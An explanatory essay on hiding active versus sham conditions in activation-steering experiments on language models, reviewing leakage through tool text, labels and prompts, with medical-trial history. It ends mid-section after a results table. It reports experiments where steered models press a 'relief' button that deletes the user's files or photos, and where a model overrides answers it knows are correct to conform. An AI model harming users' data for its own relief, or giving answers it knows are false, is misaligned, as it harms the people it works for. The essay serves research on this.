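# How language models can learn whether an intervention was active or sham in hidden-condition experiments

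## Active arms, sham arms and what it means to hide them from a model

A hidden-condition experiment on a language model compares two sets of runs. In the active arm, the experimenters intervene on the model, for instance by changing its internal processing. In the sham arm, which some studies call the placebo arm, everything looks the same to the model but there is no intervention. The experimenters don't tell the model which arm a run belongs to (the run's assignment), and the comparison depends on keeping this hidden. If the model receives a differently worded message in the active arm, or waits longer for a reply, it can respond to the wording or the wait, and the difference between the arms no longer isolates the intervention's effect. This is an example of leakage, which is any way, other than the intervention's intended effect, for information about the assignment to reach the model.

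In June 2026, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Machinic Psychopharmacology*, which reports an experiment of this kind. They gave two open-source models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, a tool named `take_drug`. The models could use it to choose one of 40 states, such as "focused", "melancholic", "caffeine" or "lsd", and set a dose. Calling the tool altered the model's internal processing in the active arm but not in the placebo arm. The setup was otherwise the same.

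### The parts of the experiment

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It bases each new token on its context window, the text it can take into account, which includes the instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier replies. The software that runs the experiment, called the harness, writes the prompts and runs the tools. It first adds a description of what each tool does to the context. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, called a tool call. The harness carries out the request (or doesn't) and adds some text to the context, called the tool reply. With most tools, the model receives only this reply, and a tool that does nothing can return exactly the same reply as one that works.

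A self-steering tool has a second channel, the model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a token. Activation steering adds another list of numbers, a vector, to the activations while the model runs. To build the vector for one state, UK AISI collected about 150 short stories with a narrator in that state, averaged the model's activations over them, and subtracted the average over neutral stories. The result is roughly the direction in which the activations move when the text is about, for example, being melancholic. Adding it pushes the model in that direction.

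The last part is the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model can reuse them when it produces later ones. Steering changes these results. If the harness steers the model over tokens 100 to 200 and then stops, the computation for token 201 still uses results from the steered tokens. The cache can therefore differ from the sham arm's even if the text up to that point is identical. Experimenters can remove this trace of steering by discarding the cache and having the model process the same text again without steering.

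### Why a sham arm is necessary

The active arm alone can't show that the steering vector caused a model's response. If a model calls the tool for "lsd" and then writes about dissolving boundaries, it may be responding to the word "lsd", which was already in the context, and drawing on the many descriptions of LSD's effects on the internet. In the placebo arm of the UK AISI study, models frequently feigned intoxication without any steering.

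Lindsey (2025) explains in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the training data contain many demonstrations of introspection, so a model can talk fluently about its inner states whether or not what it says corresponds to anything inside it. Self-reports that don't correspond to anything inside the model are confabulations, and conversation alone can't distinguish them from accurate reports.

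A sham arm deals with the problem by subtraction. The arithmetic comes from drug trials, and *Comparative oral monotherapy of psilocybin, lysergic acid diethylamide, 3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, ayahuasca, and escitalopram*, a review of trials in depression, sets it out in words. The response in the active arm consists of non-specific effects, a placebo effect and the true treatment effect. The response in the placebo arm consists of the first two only. Write *n* for the non-specific effects, *t* for the true effect, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ for the placebo effects in the active and sham arms:

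(*n* + *p*₁ + *t*) − (*n* + *p*₀) = *t* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

If expectation has the same effect in both arms, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and the comparison leaves only *t*. So the experiment can still work when the word "lsd" itself prompts reports of intoxication, provided it does so equally in both arms. But if nearly every sham run ends in such a report, steering has little room left to raise the rate. Leakage biases the comparison through the bracket on the right, by making *p*₁ and *p*₀ differ.

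### The causal picture

Let *A* be the assignment, 1 for active and 0 for sham, and let *Y* be the outcome, such as whether the model reports feeling calmer. There are two paths from one to the other:

- *A* → internal change → *Y*, the effect of interest
- *A* → *C* → *Y*, where *C* stands for the cues that the model can see

A simple comparison of the arms combines the effect of the steering with the effect of any difference in the tool's replies. Suppose the model reports feeling calmer in 60% of active runs and 30% of sham runs, and the tool replies "calm applied" in the active arm and "ok" in the sham arm. Suppose also that, with the steering off, changing the reply from "ok" to "calm applied" raises the rate by 20 points. If the two effects are additive, the steering accounts for only 10 points of the 30-point gap.

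Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* that, in a randomized trial, what a patient comes to expect after taking a drug is a mediator, a step on the way from treatment *A* to outcome *Y*. People often call this confounding, but a confounder is a common cause of treatment and outcome, and there is none when chance sets the treatment. A tool reply that depends on the arm is also a mediator, so more careful randomization or more runs won't remove its effect. The average difference between the arms is a valid estimate of the total effect of being in the active arm, but that total includes the effect of the cue and isn't the quantity most experimenters want.

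What they are after is closer to what Loewinger and colleagues recommend for psychedelic trials, the controlled direct effect. With *c* for a fixed value of the cue, it is

E[*Y*(*a* = 1, *c*) − *Y*(*a* = 0, *c*)]

or in words: the average difference in outcome between active and sham if every run had the same cue. The value can depend on which cue one fixes. A weak steering vector might change the model's reports only when the tool reply has announced an effect, in which case the paths don't add neatly and a single figure for "the effect of steering" hides something.

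Asking the model at the end of each run which arm it was in, then comparing active and sham runs only among those where it answered "active", can badly distort the estimated effect of steering, even though the aim is to hold the model's guess constant. Suppose that some runs happen to open with a dramatic sentence, which makes the model more likely both to guess "active" and to report strong effects. Active runs can lead to that guess without a dramatic opening, but sham runs mostly need one. The comparison is then between ordinary active runs and unusually dramatic sham runs, so the effect of steering appears to shrink or even change sign. Statisticians call this collider bias. Loewinger and colleagues simulated a trial of a treatment that helped every patient, and when they split the results by what patients believed they had taken, the treatment appeared to do harm.

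They also separate belief (which arm participants think they are in) from expectancy (what participants think will happen to them). Expectancy can differ between arms even when nobody can guess which arm they are in. I think this distinction applies to models almost unchanged.

A tool reply that happens to sound discouraging in one arm can lower the model's reports in that arm, even if no one could tell from the transcript whether the arm was active or sham.

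### When the model senses the intervention itself

If the harness text is identical in both arms and the model still correctly reports that something has interfered with its processing, no visible cue explains the report. Lindsey tested for such reports by using concept injection, which is activation steering with the vector of a single concept, and then asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual.

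One of Lindsey's criteria for what counts in the test is internality, which requires that the internal state influence the report without going through text the model has already produced. A model steered toward a concept may write about it obsessively for a few sentences, then use those sentences to remark on the obsession. The remark is accurate but fails the criterion, because anyone with the transcript could have made it.

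Experimenters studying introspection are looking for inner detection, and they must rule out leakage before they can claim to have found it. In a study of whether a "focused" vector improves maths scores, however, inner detection is a problem, because the model might change its approach after detecting the steering rather than because the steering made it more focused. Rewording prompts or tool replies won't remove inner detection in either kind of study.

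### Where sham controls and blinding come from

Medical researchers faced these problems much earlier. *A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases* (Kaptchuk, 2011) traces masked tests back to exorcism rites of the late sixteenth century. In the famous early case, Louis XVI appointed a commission in 1784, headed by Benjamin Franklin, to examine Anton Mesmer's "animal magnetism". The commissioners blindfolded people and told them, sometimes falsely, whether they were receiving magnetism. The subjects felt effects when they were told to expect them, whatever the magnetizer was doing. In 1800, John Haygarth used fake wooden rods to produce the same relief of rheumatic symptoms that others had claimed for metal "tractors".

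*Comparison of Internal Mammary Artery Ligation and Sham Operation for Angina Pectoris* (Dimond, Kittle and Crockett, 1960) describes a sham procedure in the modern sense. Surgeons at the time treated angina, chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart, by tying off two arteries in the chest. Of the eighteen patients in the study, thirteen had the real operation. The other five had a similar incision that exposed the arteries, but the surgeon left the arteries untied. All five reported lasting improvement, as did ten of the thirteen. One sham patient said he "could feel the difference the moment the arteries were tied off". Exercise electrocardiograms improved in neither group. Although only five patients had the sham operation, their improvement was enough to show that patients' reports of relief could not establish that the real operation worked.

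Neither the patients nor the cardiologists who assessed them knew who had had which operation, but the surgeon did. The FDA's 1998 text of the international guideline E9 defines standard terms for these arrangements. In a single-blind trial, either the subject or the investigators know the treatment, but not both. In a double-blind trial, neither the subject nor any staff involved in treatment or evaluation know it. A newer definition, which ACRP's *Blinding/Masking* quotes from the guideline E6(R3), is looser about which staff must be unaware. In an experiment on a model, the harness has the surgeon's role, since it must apply the steering in one arm only. The person or model that grades the transcripts has the cardiologists' role and can stay blind.

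Patients can also work out which treatment they received from its effects, which is called functional unblinding. *Psilocybin Therapy for Clinicians With Symptoms of Depression From Frontline Care* compared psilocybin with niacin in 30 participants. When participants swallowed the capsule, all of them and all the facilitators reported not knowing which drug it was. Two hours later, they could tell the two drugs apart with 100% precision. The trial used outside raters who had no contact with the therapists, which protects the ratings but doesn't address the patients' own expectations.

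Those expectations can distort results in both arms. In its final guidance on psychedelic trials, the FDA warns that patients who notice perceptual changes may expect to benefit, and that patients on placebo who notice nothing may expect not to (Al-Faruque (2026), in *Psychedelics*, quotes the guidance at length). The gap between the arms can therefore widen because results worsen on placebo as well as because they improve on the active drug. The same could happen with a model if the sham tool returned a flat "no change".

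The evidence is weaker for milder drugs. *Comparative efficacy of placebos in short-term antidepressant trials for major depression* cites a re-analysis of one antidepressant trial. Side effects were more pronounced among patients whom the clinicians guessed to be on active treatment, and the drugs' advantage over placebo was larger in that group. The difference in side effects suggests that they revealed which arm patients were in. The larger advantage is harder to interpret because it comes from splitting patients by a guess made after treatment, the same analysis that gave misleading results in the simulated trial. Many trials don't check whether the blinding held. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a 2026 review of 112 randomized psychedelic trials, of which fewer than a third did.

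### What is different about a model

A harness can return exactly the same text in the active and sham arms, and a file comparison can confirm the match. Disguising a treatment is less exact in medicine. The FDA notes that even putting two drugs into matching capsules can change how they act in the body, so the disguise may alter the treatment. In a model experiment, the match is guaranteed only for text the harness writes. Once the model writes something under steering, the transcripts can diverge, unless the harness also fills in the model's turn with prewritten text, called a prefill.

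The other difference works against the experimenter. A patient may forget a doctor's careless remark, but a model can consult its whole record at every step, as long as the record stays in the context window. A stray word in the second tool reply is still there verbatim forty turns later, along with every other reply that might help to interpret it. If the harness keeps the KV cache, the record also includes traces of steering that don't appear in the transcript.

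Information about the assignment can reach a model in several ways. Tool descriptions, tool replies, prompts and labels may differ between the arms, including the names of the conditions. Timing can reveal the arm through a delay or through the order of runs and messages. If steering changes what the model writes, the model can pick up clues when it reads that text back. The model may also be able to detect the intervention internally, even when the text and timing match exactly.

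## What tool descriptions and tool replies reveal

A tool adds text to the model's context at several points, and the active and sham arms can differ at any of them. Comparing only the replies isn't enough, because the model reads some of this text, such as the tool's description, before it calls the tool.

### Where the arms can differ within a tool call

A hypothetical tool, `set_state`, lets a model pick a state and a strength. Its definition has a name, a description and a list of parameters, the values the model must supply. The model reads all of this before any call, so a difference between the active and sham definitions can affect even the runs in which it never uses the tool. Someone writing a separate sham tool could easily introduce such a difference by leaving out the `strength` parameter because the sham has no use for it.

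A model can't learn its condition from a tool definition that is the same in both arms, even if the tool has a suggestive name, such as `take_drug` in the UK AISI study. This also applies to any steering vector names in the parameter list.

The model then writes its call, for example `set_state("calm", 0.6)`. A real steering function accepts fewer inputs than a dummy does. If the model passes "high" as the strength, the active harness fails because it can't multiply a vector by a word. The sham harness skips the multiplication, so only models in the active arm get an error message.

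Most accidental differences arise in the reply. These are invented examples:

| Part of the reply | Active arm | Sham arm |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "State applied" | "Request received" |
| Length | several named fields | one word |
| Status field | `"applied": true` | `"applied": false` |
| Echoed setting | `"strength": 0.6` | `"strength": 0.0` |
| Error | "Vector file not found" | never occurs |
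| Missing value | `"layer": 20` | `"layer": null` |

A field for elapsed time can differ too, even if every word matches.

A model usually receives replies from only one arm, so it can't compare the two arms, but a single reply can still reveal a sham. If the model requests a strength of 0.6 and the tool returns 0.0, it has good reason to conclude that the tool did nothing. Other differences, such as "State applied" versus "Request received", are too slight to support a guess but can still affect expectancy. If the same model uses both a working tool and a fake one in a single conversation, it can compare their replies directly, and even a missing full stop is enough to distinguish them.

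### A leaking reply and its repair

Suppose a model calls `set_state("calm", 0.6)` and the harness returns one of these:

```
Active arm:   {"status": "ok", "state": "calm", "strength": 0.6}
Sham arm:     ok
```

A tool's reply can unintentionally reveal whether the intervention was active. The harness may pass the steering function's output straight to the model, and the sham arm has no steering function to produce such output.

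Adding the missing fields to the sham reply removes this leak only if their values match those in the active reply. A truthful strength of 0.0 makes the leak worse. Copying the requested strength, 0.6, works as long as the active harness applies exactly what the model asked for. If the harness caps strength at 1.0 to keep the model coherent and the model asks for 3, the active reply will contain 1.0 and the sham reply will contain 3.

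It's safer to return less:

```
Both arms:    {"status": "ok"}
```

The harness records the strength it actually applied in a log that the model can't read. If the model needs to see which request went through, the harness can repeat the model's own arguments, which are already in the context. Running the sham through the same code with the strength set to zero makes most of these mismatches less likely.

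Error messages can also reveal the assignment. The harness should check the model's arguments before it looks up the assignment, so that an invalid strength such as "high" produces the same message in both arms. Some failures can happen only in the active arm, for instance when a vector file is missing. The experimenter can stop these runs instead of showing the model an error. But if the experimenter drops only these runs, and failures are more common when models ask for unusual states, the remaining active runs will contain fewer unusual requests than the sham runs. Pairing each active run with a sham run, and dropping both when one fails, limits this imbalance.

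### How far wording alone moves a model's reports

The harm from a mismatch depends on how strongly models respond to such text. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, measured this with a tool that did nothing. The test is based on the idea that a model's report on its state during a task should not change when only the wording around the task does.

The models had to submit data through a tool called `submit_data`, which rejected every submission and gave a new requirement each time. The task was impossible by design, because real progress could have changed the models' reports by itself. Nobody told the models it was impossible, and none of the 200 runs succeeded. Every tool call had to include a short label for the model's current state and a rating of its "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress), so the models gave their ratings during the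 task rather than in a questionnaire at the end.

In the treatment condition, the models also had a tool called `reset_state`. It was described as resetting internal processing to a baseline and clearing internal caches, and was recommended for use "when you notice elevated processing strain or resistance". The tool only added the text "Processing state reset complete. System returned to baseline." to the context. In the control condition, the models instead had a tool called `check_status`, which was described as providing diagnostic information. It returned "System operational. All services running normally. Continue with your task."

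Szeider tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which were leading commercial models in October 2025. Each model did ten runs per condition. The main comparison covers 80 runs with about 4,000 tool calls, and three follow-up conditions added 120 runs.

The main measure is the difference between a model's rating in the call to `reset_state` and its rating in the next call. Over 283 uses of the tool, ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.39). The table gives the average change for each model and results from two of the follow-up conditions, which the next part explains.

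| Model | Relief tool | Relief description only | Relief reply only | Neutral tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | −1.14 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −0.57 |

The neutral tool matters because ratings could well fall after any tool call. The model has usually just had a submission rejected when it calls `reset_state`, and the reply it then gets contains no rejection. Grok's ratings fell by 0.57 points after a status check, so this effect seems to be real. Across the four models combined, the relief tool lowered ratings by 0.87 points more than the neutral tool did. For GPT-5.1 alone, the difference was 0.27 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.13). Its average rating was only 2.08 when it called the tool, so it had little room to fall.

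The state labels that models wrote alongside the numbers hardly changed. Over all uses, positive labels rose from 34.5% to 39.4% and negative ones fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, differences well within chance. One pair from Opus did shift, from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a 3. The finding is therefore about the numerical ratings, and it would be a stretch to say that the models wrote as if they felt relieved.

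### Why some of the fall would happen anyway

The models chose when to call the tool. If they tended to call it when their ratings were unusually high, the next rating would be lower on average whatever the tool did, an effect called regression to the mean. Szeider raises this problem and answers it by pointing to the neutral tool. The models also chose when to call that tool, and their ratings fell much less after those calls.

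That answer is only partly convincing. According to the tool descriptions, the model should call the relief tool when strain is high and the neutral tool when it needs diagnostics. Calls to the relief tool should therefore happen more often at peaks of strain, which would produce more regression to the mean. The relief tool's description could also inflate the "before" rating directly, because a model that has to rate its strain in the same call that requests relief has a reason to give a high rating. The numbers of calls are also lopsided, with only 10 observations of the neutral tool from Opus and 11 from Gemini, against 159 of the relief tool from Grok alone.

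Timing is unlikely to explain all of the study's results. Opus's ratings averaged 3.01 over the treatment runs but were about 2.6 in the calls after a reset. Regression to the mean would bring ratings back towards the average, but there is no obvious reason for it to push them below that.

The other result doesn't depend on when the models called the tool. Ratings rose over a session in both conditions as rejections accumulated, but they rose less when the relief tool was available. From the first ten calls to the calls after the fortieth, Grok's average rose by 1.26 points with the relief tool and 2.78 with the neutral one. The corresponding figures were 0.65 and 1.60 for Opus, 0.47 and 1.74 for GPT-5.1, and 0.62 and 0.75 for Gemini. Grok spent 32.2% of its calls on the relief tool, against 10.0% on the neutral one, and so had fewer submissions rejected, which may explain part of its difference.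 GPT-5.1 used the two tools almost equally often (13.0% and 12.6% of calls), and its ratings still rose much less with the relief tool. With ten runs per condition and no confidence intervals on these changes, the evidence is only suggestive. Having the harness trigger the tool at random moments would settle the question of timing.

The lower ratings also lasted. Five calls after a reset, Gemini's ratings were still 1.45 points below their level at the reset, and Opus's were 1.33 points below. By then, Grok's ratings had regained about half of their initial drop, and GPT-5.1's had regained most of a smaller drop. Grok's average is hard to interpret because Grok used the tool in almost a third of its calls and would often have used it again within those five calls. In all four models, the first use in a run produced a somewhat larger drop than later uses, but the differences were small enough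 to be due to chance.

### Description against reply

The relief tool's description and reply were both suggestive, so Szeider ran two further conditions to separate their effects. One kept the relief description but used a plainer reply, "Processing state has been reset. Continue with your task." The other kept the relief reply but used a plainer description, which offered to reset the processing state and "get a fresh start".

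With the relief description alone, ratings fell by 1.29 points overall, about as much as with the full treatment. With the relief reply alone, GPT-5.1's ratings didn't change, Gemini's fell as much as with the description alone, and Opus's and Grok's fell by amounts in between. Szeider concludes that the description is the main cause of the drop. The statistical support comes mostly from Grok, where the description had a clearly larger effect than the reply (*p* = 0.015). The difference was borderline for Opus (*p* = 0.087) and absent for Gemini.

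The plainer texts weaken the comparison because they still mention a reset. The plainer reply, "Processing state has been reset", differs from the original mainly in lacking "System returned to baseline", so a model in the description-only condition still read a confirmation that something had happened to its processing. The study also has no condition that combines the plainer description with the plainer reply, so it can't show whether Gemini's drop of 1.61 points in the reply-only condition came from the reply or from calling any tool that offers a reset. The neutral tool can't settle this because it has a different name and purpose.

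The tool's description was in the context before and after each call, so it can't by itself explain a change from one call to the next. After the call, however, the model had used a tool with that description. One plausible account is that the description set up an expectation, which the call then triggered, and that the reply contributed little because the model already expected what would follow. Matching a sham tool's replies to those of the active tool is therefore not enough if their descriptions differ.

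### An instruction to ignore the wording

In the last follow-up condition, the models had the full relief tool, but the system prompt effectively disclosed that the tool was a sham. The prompt told them to rate only whether their submissions were succeeding, and warned that language about "strain" or "baseline" was cosmetic and didn't indicate any change to their processing.

Ratings fell anyway for two of the models. Grok's dropped by 1.12 points. Gemini's dropped by an estimated 2.41 points, more than without the instruction, but one run contributed 17 of the 45 observations and showed almost no change. The statistical model weighted every run equally, so that run had little effect on the estimate. A simple average over the observations gives a drop of 1.71 points. GPT-5.1 used the tool too rarely for a useful estimate.

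Opus did not call the tool in any of its ten runs with the instruction, although it had called it 32 times without the instruction. Text about a tool can change whether the model uses it as well as what the model reports afterwards. If the wording differs between the arms and an experimenter analyses only the runs with a tool call, those runs may not be comparable across arms.

The result suggests that a cue can affect Grok and Gemini even when the prompt states that the cue means nothing. Experimenters who leave a mismatch between the arms may therefore not solve the problem by telling the model to disregard it.

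### Two readings, and what the study measures

Szeider offers two readings of the results. On the first, nothing relevant changed inside the models, and their ratings were unfaithful reports that fit the story of a reset. On the second, reading about a reset changed the models' processing and they reported that change accurately, just as a patient who takes a sugar pill can truthfully report less pain. The reports would then be faithful, but the state they describe would depend on wording that has nothing to do with the task.

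The ratings alone aren't enough to choose between these interpretations. That would require examining the models' activations, but the study used commercial models through an interface that returned only their text. In either case, the ratings changed with the wording, although the task remained equally hopeless.

None of the conditions contained a real intervention, so the study measured the effect of a cue, not whether an assignment leaks. In the earlier formula, the true effect *t* was zero throughout, and the differences between conditions correspond to *p*₁ − *p*₀. An experiment with the relief text in its active arm and the neutral text in its sham arm could report an improvement of nearly a point on a seven-point scale even if its steering vector did nothing.

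These two tools differed in name, purpose, description and reply. Most accidental mismatches are much smaller, so these figures don't show how much a stray `strength` field would change a model's ratings.

### Tools that work and tools that only seem to

Later experiments combine a real intervention with tool text that reveals little about it. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) gave the open-weight model OLMo-2-32B two tools for controlling its own steering. They described `adjust_context` as applying an "adjustment" to the model's internal processing, the effect of which "is not documented". The other tool, `reset_context`, cleared any adjustment from the next response. In the published transcripts, the harness returned no reply to either tool, and the next user message was the same whichever tool the model had called.

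From the second time the tools were offered, the harness steered the model by default with a positive-state vector, a negative-state vector or a random direction. The model called the reset tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering and about 21% at half that strength. The rate was 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% for random directions. The tool text was the same throughout, so it can't explain these differences. The reset tool's description also has no instruction to use the tool when the model notices strain. The relief tool in the earlier study had such an instruction, which was a weakness.

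Neither tool had a sham version. In one transcript, the model called `adjust_context` and then wrote that the adjustment "seems to have provided a subtle enhancement". The tool had applied positive steering at half strength, but without a sham tool for comparison, we can't tell whether the model would have written the same sentence after calling a tool that did nothing.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, included a sham tool. They extracted a steering vector from sentences about painful situations and used it to steer three sizes of Qwen 2.5 (7B, 32B and 72B), which they had fine-tuned to stop them from denying feelings whenever they were asked about their state. The model repeatedly had to choose between two buttons, one of which it was told would relieve its pain. Pressing this button switched the steering off for the rest of the trial in one arm and changed nothing in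 the other. The reply was "Done." in both arms.

The prompts and random seeds also matched, so the two arms were identical up to the first press of the relief button. Selecting trials by something the model did is normally risky, but whether the button worked couldn't have influenced the first press, so it is legitimate to compare only the trials in which the model pressed the button.

In five of the button pairs, the relief button also did some harm, such as deleting the user's files, and the alternative was a switch connected to nothing. The two larger models pressed the same button again in 24–72% of trials after a press that ended the steering, compared with 88–97% after a fake press. The tool replies were matched between real and fake presses, so the difference can't have come from the harness text.

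The models may have stopped pressing for a reason other than relief, although an earlier version of the paper had the phrase "act to relieve it" in its title. When Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 32B model with random vectors, the gap was 52 points, almost as large as the 58 points with the pain vector. They now interpret the gap as a response to whether steering is on. Without steering, these two models almost never choose a harmful button, so switching it off may restore their usual behaviour. A matched reply rules out one explanation of a difference between the arms, but the others still need to be tested.

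The same experiment shows how a description can hide a real difference. When the relief button did no harm and the alternative did nothing, the 32B model pressed the relief button again in 98.8% of trials after real relief and 97.9% after fake relief. The label made this button the obvious choice whether or not the steering was still on, which left almost no room for the two rates to differ. Labels also shifted the model's first choices, made before either button had done anything. Under steering, the 32B model chose to press a button that deleted the user's photos 55% of the time when the description began with a promise to relieve the model's pain, and 73% of the time when it began with a promise to reset the model's internal state.

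Removing the descriptions avoids this but makes the task much harder. With unlabelled buttons, the 32B model pressed again in 57.7% of trials after a real press and 79.7% after a fake one. The gap was only about three points in the 72B model, and the 7B model pressed again more often after a real press. The only feedback is "Done.", so the model can learn what a button does only by detecting a change in its own processing. Tagliabue and colleagues point out that the earlier part of the context still carries traces of steering after it stops, which makes the change harder to detect. In further tests with unlabelled buttons, they found no sign that the model sought relief, but they caution that it may have been unable to detect relief.

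*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) gives that caution some support. Ferrara steered models with the same kind of pain vector and then asked them whether anything had changed. The released version of Qwen2.5-32B reported no change all 17,640 times, whether or not it had been steered. Silent tool replies keep the assignment hidden, but an experimenter who uses them and gets the same results in both arms still has to show that the model could have detected a difference.

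## What prompts, labels and messages reveal

A tool's reply is a small part of what a model reads during an experiment. The context window also contains the system prompt, file and setting names, and any messages from a user or a second model playing the user. Any of these can spoil the comparison between the active and sham arms.

### Leakage and suggestion

Wording that differs between the arms is leakage. If both arms share the wording, it can't reveal the arm, but it can still lead the model to expect that something will happen, which is suggestion. For example, Szeider's relief description would be leakage if only the active arm contained it and suggestion if both did.

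Suppose a system prompt contains the sentence "You may notice changes in your processing." These invented figures show how often a model might then report a change:

| Where the sentence appears | Sham arm | Active arm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arm | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| Both arms | 80% | 84% | 4 points |
| Active arm only | 5% | 84% | 79 points |

When both arms include the sentence, the comparison is still fair, but in most sham runs the model reports an intervention that didn't happen (a false alarm). The gap shrinks to 4 points, although steering still produces a report in about a fifth of the runs where the model would otherwise report nothing, as it did without the sentence. When only the active arm includes the sentence, the gap is 79 points, and nearly all of it comes from the wording.

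Suggestion can also enlarge an effect. A model that normally denies having inner states may report nothing in either arm until the prompt gives it a reason to look. Explanatory documents like those Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their model might provide that reason. Some false alarms come from a model's general tendency to answer yes rather than from suggestion.

Comparing the two arms' files will expose leakage, because the texts differ, but not suggestion, which comes from wording the arms share. To see how much that wording matters, experimenters have to run both arms under more than one prompt.

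### Names that give the arm away

Experimenters need names for the arms, and those names easily end up where the model can read them. A model that works with files may list a folder called `runs/placebo/042`. The harness may show `condition="control"` among a tool's parameters, or offer the sham tool as `steer_null`. Error messages often include the full path of the file that failed, and a system prompt built from a template may still have "baseline config" at the top.

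Labelling the conditions with opaque codes, such as `q7` for active and `m2` for sham, only partly solves the problem if the codes stay the same throughout the experiment. The text still differs between the arms, and a model can respond differently to two strings even if nothing tells it what they stand for. Codes such as "A" and "B" or "1" and "0" are worse, because they already have associations. Even people's names can affect a model's responses. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of studies that simulate societies with language models, re-ran a simulation in which agents chose friends from a list of names and friend counts. The original researchers had to shuffle the names to correct for the model's bias toward particular ones.

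A model can also learn what a fixed code means. If the runs share a notes file, and the notes under `q7` describe odd effects while those under `m2` don't, `q7` soon becomes as informative as the word "active".

Drawing a new random code for every run deals with both problems, since the code then has no relation to the arm. It doesn't help if the surrounding text reveals what the code stands for. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports a similar leak in research on explanations of classifiers. To test an explanation, researchers have a second model use it to predict the classifier's answers. They replace the class names with anonymous labels so that the second model can't solve the task itself. Explanations that only revealed which label stood for which class scored better than the other concept-based explanations, although they contained no information about the classifier.

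A prompt may still reveal the treatment after its name is removed, so this is worth checking. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026), which tests models that predict clinical trial results, checks this by having a model try to guess the class of treatment from a prompt that no longer names the treatment.

*LeakBench* (2026) studies a different kind of leakage, but its design would also suit condition labels. Agents that build medical prediction models sometimes use data that wouldn't exist yet at the time of the prediction. The benchmark tests whether column names influence that choice by presenting the same data under the original names, under codes such as `f_01`, and under misleading names that make the leaking columns sound legitimate. An experimenter could likewise run the sham arm under its true name, under a code, and under the active arm's name. If the model's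 reports change with the name while the steering is off, the name is influencing the reports.

Asking a model to ignore a label works less well than removing it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to make decisions about people as if they "didn't know" each person's race and gender. This instruction moved the answers further from those the models gave when the text omitted these facts, and it made the models answer "yes" much more often.

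### What naming the experiment can do

In the August 2026 preprint *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose measured how strongly naming an experiment can affect a language model's behaviour. Bose ran versions of five classic psychology experiments on language models. The system prompt either named the experiment, for instance as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, or presented the identical task as routine work. Bose also varied whether the material was from textbooks or invented, and whether the model was given a one-sentence personality description. Every combination ran with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items.

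The design suits the question, and Bose chose the outcome measures before collecting data, but the execution is weaker. Three models were given the conformity test, but only gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was given the other four tests. The 120 trials behind each conformity rate repeat a small set of items, so they aren't independent, and the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. One reported rate, 0.4% of 120 trials, works out to about half a trial, which isn't a possible count. These problems would matter for a small effect, but the main effect here is very large.

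In Asch's experiment, a participant judges which of three lines matches a fourth after several confederates have all given the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group without the label, but with it did so in 83.3% of critical trials (95% confidence interval 75.6 to 88.9), and in 39.2% when strings of invented symbols replaced the lines. Its conforming replies stated the correct answer and then overrode it, so the conformity didn't come from misjudging the lines.

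The two Llama models rarely or never conformed, with or without the label. In the other experiments, the label was necessary for a framing effect (a change in choices when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses) but made little difference to anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate). So a label that has no effect on one model or task may have a large effect on another. The label can also combine with the rest of the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials when the labelled prompt also described it as valuing group harmony, though that description could well have produced some conformity by itself.

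Bose cautions that the label may work as an instruction. "Asch conformity experiment" more or less states what the participant should do, so the model could have produced the result without recognising the experiment. Mislabelling the conformity task, for example as an anchoring study, would help separate these explanations, but Bose hasn't run that test.

The study had no hidden arm, so it measured the effect of a cue, and that cue named the whole experiment. A prompt that named the experiment in both arms of a steering study would be a form of suggestion. The study did not test names for the arms, but "placebo" also implies an expected result, that nothing will happen, so it would probably influence a model that responds to "Asch".

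### A sham message made of the same words

When the intervention is a message, the sham arm needs a different message that matches it in every other respect. Santana and Vico (2026) tried a very literal match in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, 50 tasks that needed a broken command-line tool, which always returned the same error. Once the model had made at least five attempts and its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, had risen well above baseline, the harness inserted a message in the user's turn. Each task ran under six conditions, making 300 episodes.

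The relational message acknowledged the difficulty, told the model it wasn't at fault, allowed it to stop and accepted whatever it decided. The technical message suggested a possible cause and another approach. Each had a first-person version ("I can see...") and an impersonal one ("System notice: ..."). The fifth message was the first-person relational text with its words shuffled into nonsense, and the sixth condition had no message. The table also gives each message's length.

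| Message | Words | Gave up | Mean attempts | Attention to message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% | 33.2 | – |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 8% | 33.4 | 0.25 |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 12% | 32.7 | 0.30 |
| Relational, first person | 36 | 36% | 26.7 | 0.43 |
| Relational, impersonal | 42 | 14% | 31.0 | 0.47 |
| Relational, scrambled | 36 | 8% | 33.3 | 0.55 |

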